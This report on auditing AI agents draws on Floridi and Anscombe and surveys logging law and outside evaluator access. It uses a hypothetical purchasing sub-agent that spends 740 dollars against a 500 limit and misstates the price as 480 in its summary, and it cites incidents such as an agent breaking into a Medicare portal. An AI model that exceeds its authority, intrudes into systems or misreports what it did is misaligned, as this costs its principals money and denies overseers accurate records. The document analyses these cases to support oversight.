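The charge of relativism seems too strong. People choose a detector's variables, but not whether a particular cat sets it off. Manna's other point is harder to answer and matters in practice. The branch moved even though the newer detector didn't register it. Likewise, a second order placed through an unlogged script is still an order. The auditor should write "this log shows no second order" and add whether the log could have recorded one.

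### What an observed signal leaves open

A variable can also have a value for the wrong reason. A warm toy on wheels would set off the newer detector just as a cat does, and agents have written false entries into their own transcripts. Floridi could rightly reply that the observer has then observed something other than the cat, but the detector gives the same alarm. He doesn't define "successful", so his account doesn't explain how to recognise an unsuccessful observation. Goldman's test of reliability would help to explain this.

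Even a genuine signal may not identify its source. Floridi's definition requires the *same* thing to be observable in both spaces, and assumes we know it is the same. If two similar cats live next door, the detector can't show which one walked past. The supplier in the purchasing case has the same problem with an account that several agents share.

Detecting an action doesn't necessarily show what caused it. The older detector registers only that a branch moved, not whether the wind or somebody behind the hedge moved it. Similarly, a log may show that a certain sub-agent placed an order, but not whether the cause was a manager's instruction, a hidden prompt on a web page or a fault in the harness.

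A motion detector cannot detect permission either, because a gardener and a burglar may move the same way and give off the same heat. To tell whether the person is allowed to be there, somebody has to compare the observation with a rule and a record of who has permission.

Essays on "witnessed presence" add responsibility to this list. *Being here* draws on Floridi's criticism of the standard view, but points out that courts want more than an observer. A witness has to stand behind an account of what happened. A log can't do that, but the company or supplier that produces it can, for example by signing a statement about how it made the log and what the log omits.

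### Anscombe's shopping list

Floridi's account describes an agent from the outside. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know, without observation, what they are doing on purpose. Someone writing with their eyes closed knows which words they are writing, though they may have to look to check that the words are legible.

Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

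The purchasing case contains both kinds of mistake. The manager's limit was 500 dollars and the order cost 740, so the order was wrong. The sub-agent's summary gave the price as 480 dollars, so the summary was wrong too. An auditor who only compares the documents will find three numbers that disagree, but has to know what each document was for to decide which number to correct.

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a leading objection to Anscombe. In his example, someone presses hard with a pen to make ten carbon copies at once, but doubts that the pressure will reach the last sheet. If it does, the writer has made ten copies intentionally without knowing it at the time. One reply is that the writer still knew, without looking, what they were writing and what they were trying to do. This reply saves part of Anscombe's claim, but it also means that even the person acting may have to look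 to learn the result.

It is an open question whether language models have anything like this knowledge of their own actions. An auditor can't assume that they do, and the knowledge wouldn't help much in the purchasing case. Anscombe's claim is about what a person is doing now, and an agent that answers questions about an order afterwards is more like the detective reading old notes. Even if the sub-agent knew exactly what it was trying to buy, it couldn't work out from that what the supplier charged.

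### Where was the agent that spent 740 dollars?

Floridi doesn't discuss AI agents that place orders or auditors who check them, so applying his account to the purchasing case extends it. The sub-agent ran in the United States, but it was forward present in Singapore because the supplier's system there could register its order. How much of it was present there, or anywhere else, depends on what each system could register.

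| Observer | What it can register | What is present to it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Account, products, price, time | A buyer who uses the company's account |
| Bank | Payer, recipient, amount, date | A payment of 740 dollars, but no agent |
| Auditor with the default log | Tool name, duration, errors | A call to `place_order` that ended without an error |
| Auditor with a log that includes content | The same, plus arguments and results | An order for a licence and a support contract, with a total of 740 dollars |

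The log makes the sub-agent backward present to the auditor, but only at the log's level of abstraction. The default log, for example, doesn't show the overspending. Reading either log doesn't make the auditor present in the sandbox, because it changes nothing there.

The agent in Ireland is a harder case. It started the job that led to the purchase, but the supplier has no field to record it, so on Floridi's account it was absent from Singapore. If the order had included a signed chain of delegations, the supplier could have identified the Irish agent and the manager who set the limit, and both would have been present in Singapore in a weak sense. But responsibility can't depend on this kind of presence, because a manager who approves a purchase is responsible for it whether or not the supplier sees the manager's name.

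Floridi's definition also doesn't mention time. The sub-agent may have stopped running weeks before the auditor opens the log. In a chapter of Goldberg's book, the historian Martin Jay describes a similar delay in astronomy, where light from a distant star shows the star as it was when the light left it. A log likewise shows the agent as it was when the harness wrote the entry.

For these reasons, "the agent was in the supplier's system" is a poor sentence for an audit report. It could mean that the agent sent an order, read a page or took over the server. "The supplier's system recorded an order for 740 dollars from the company's account" is better because it names the observer and what it recorded. The auditor can then explain separately why the order came from the sub-agent.

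## Who may see the records, and how long must they be kept?

An auditor can report that the supplier's system recorded an order for 740 dollars only if the supplier still has that record and lets the auditor see it. The company in the purchasing case controls its own harness's transcript, but it depends mostly on its contracts for the records of the model provider, the cloud host and the supplier. A few laws require somebody to keep records of an AI system or to show them to outsiders, but the main ones don't apply until the end of 2027 or later.

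### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* lists the three purposes these logs must serve under the Act: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping its provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor its operation.

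The article specifies which fields to log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a provider could argue that it is enough to log the names and durations of tool calls, but that log would omit details such as the price of an order.

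Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both set a minimum of six months (*EU AI Act Article 12 delay*, 2026), though other laws, especially on data protection, may change the period. Under Article 21, a public authority can see the provider's logs if it gives reasons for its request. The Act gives no such right to a customer or supplier who has lost money.

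Records kept for six months would still have been available when the Medicare case came to light after almost 83 days. They might have been deleted by August, when Anthropic found the fourth incident, which took place in January.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Article 12*).

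Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The uses in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Buying software licences isn't one of them, so the agent in the purchasing case is probably outside Article 12, however much money it can spend. If the company used the same agent to rank job applicants, it would probably be high-risk. And if the vendor hadn't intended the agent for hiring, Article 25 would make the company the provider, with all the provider's duties.

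The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. OpenAI's agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases were running in the company's own training and tests, so Article 12 probably wouldn't have required logs of them either.

### Annual audits in Illinois

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Under its law, SB 315, each "large frontier developer" must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law and assess its internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York also have laws on frontier AI, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires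 independent audits.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

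An Illinois audit examines the developer's compliance, so it wouldn't show who ordered a support contract. The law's rule on reporting incidents is more relevant to that kind of question. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that developers must notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It isn't clear that a break-in like the one at Medicare would count as critical.

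### Standards and guidance

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, goes further than either law but is not binding. Its companion report on agents defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. The report recommends that developers log tool calls with their parameters and outcomes, the plans the agent rejected, and how retrieved information affected its decisions. It also recommends that they give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.

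The part about rejected plans is hard to fulfil because such a record would come from the agent's own reasoning and have the weaknesses of any self-report.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs but doesn't mention tamper-evidence, so a provider could apparently satisfy it with an ordinary file that any administrator can edit. Bengio and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the EU's requirements when they write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive.

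A control in ISO/IEC 42001, the general standard for managing AI from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, has an organisation decide when to keep event logs, which must at least cover whenever the system is in use. ISO/IEC 24970, a more specific standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. In the United States, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. According to the Singapore Consensus, related NIST work covers agents' identity, authorisation and security, which would help to show who acted but doesn't specify how long to keep the evidence.

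| Text | Who it is for | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | At least six months' retention | Yes, from the same dates |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year | Yes, from 2028 |
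| Singapore Consensus | Developers, deployers, operators of orchestration layers | Logs that allow reconstruction | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Event logs at least while the system is in use | Only if a contract requires it |
| NIST's work on agents | Developers and deployers | Standards for identity and security | No |

### What short retention removes

A full transcript may contain customers' names, passwords, source code and confidential prices. EU data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it. In its guidance on agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, Google adds that the logs are a target for attackers. Many business customers therefore want their model provider to keep as little as possible.

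In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for its API, the service that connects other companies' software to its models, allowed it to keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Suppose the sub-agent placed its order on 3 March and the company read its bank statement on 1 April, 29 days later. Under the standard terms, the company would have had at most one day left to ask for the provider's copy, and the provider might already have deleted it. If zero retention had been arranged, the provider would not have kept a copy at all.

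A court can sometimes stop the deletion. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not preserve zero-retention customers' data, because OpenAI had not stored it.

A company that wants zero retention should therefore have its own harness save the full context and every reply. The company would then have the evidence, but the provider could no longer confirm that the records hadn't been altered.

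### Four ways to protect the content

*Redaction* removes names and secrets before an investigator sees the record. It may also remove the fact in dispute, and the person who decides what to remove may have an interest in the result. If the company blacks out every employee's name, the auditor can't tell whether the person who approved the licence also approved the support contract. Replacing each name with a fixed label, such as "Person 7", preserves that information. Redaction also changes an entry's hash, so a logging system should separately hash each field that may need redacting later.

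Storing hashes in place of content lets the company delete a customer's data without breaking the hash chain, but an investigator can't recover a deleted document from its hash. Short entries, however, can be guessed from a plain hash. There are only 100,000 possible prices below 1,000 dollars, counted in cents, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second to find the one that matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, but somebody has to keep that number, because without it nobody can check even a genuine document against the hash.

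*Named auditors* can read everything, so this option loses the least evidence. It takes longer because of contracts and security checks, and readers have to trust conclusions they can't verify. The auditor also becomes a target for attackers. In March 2026 a researcher at METR ran agents on a publicly accessible machine, and an attacker used a fault in the machine's login check to steal a key for public AI models. METR (2026) believes the attackers in its security incidents obtained no sensitive data, but some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle.

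*User-held logs* keep the content away from the provider altogether. OpenAI has recommended something similar, a ledger in which users can see what an agent did for them. But an investigator would have to ask every user separately for their logs, and a user who misused an agent has good reason to delete theirs.

For the 740-dollar order, the company would do best to keep the full text of anything connected with a payment for as long as a dispute is possible, delete the rest sooner, and have a witness store hashes of everything.

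### What outside evaluators have obtained so far

All these remedies assume that investigators will have access. On 28 July 2026, 12 days after Hugging Face announced the attack, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and see complete transcripts or recreate the environment. They should also be able to interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though basic facts from a narrower one could be published sooner. The team at OpenAI in August had six days and couldn't query the main model.

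In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their offices before anything goes wrong. Both companies also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators when they signed the voluntary White House accord, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic began giving METR access in October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

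| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told about others | Pre-approved researchers |
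| Publication | No veto, but narrowly defined redactions | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms are better for an investigator, but NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR still has no access to customer data. METR could therefore examine how Anthropic monitors its agents but probably couldn't read the transcript of a customer's purchasing agent. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

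The most serious restriction at OpenAI concerns internal-only models. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal ran on one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* suggests that if Transluce found a similar run during its pilot, it couldn't publish the result, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive it unredacted.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company decline to confirm the kind of remark that an inquiry often depends on. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that it did.

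Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise but welcomes them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to start them.

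### Access that a company can't refuse

Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work may well be similar, but Anthropic can presumably choose who inspects it and end the arrangement, which a bank can't do.

The Illinois law will make part of this access compulsory in 2028, but the developer will still choose and pay the auditor. A lawsuit can bring access sooner, because a US court can order a company to hand over relevant documents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But lawsuits are slow, and each side looks for evidence that helps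 its own case.

Some critics want investigations closer to those that follow air accidents. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for OpenAI to allow "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence, and for legislation if companies won't do this voluntarily after serious incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand records and testimony. Manufacturers help with the technical work, but the Board writes the report.

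Aviation also has a useful compromise on privacy. Under US law, the NTSB may not release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. Someone investigating an AI incident could likewise read every transcript and publish only the steps that led to the harm.

Even the NTSB's powers don't help when a recording no longer exists. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running and overwrote the sound of the accident, because it stored only the last two hours.
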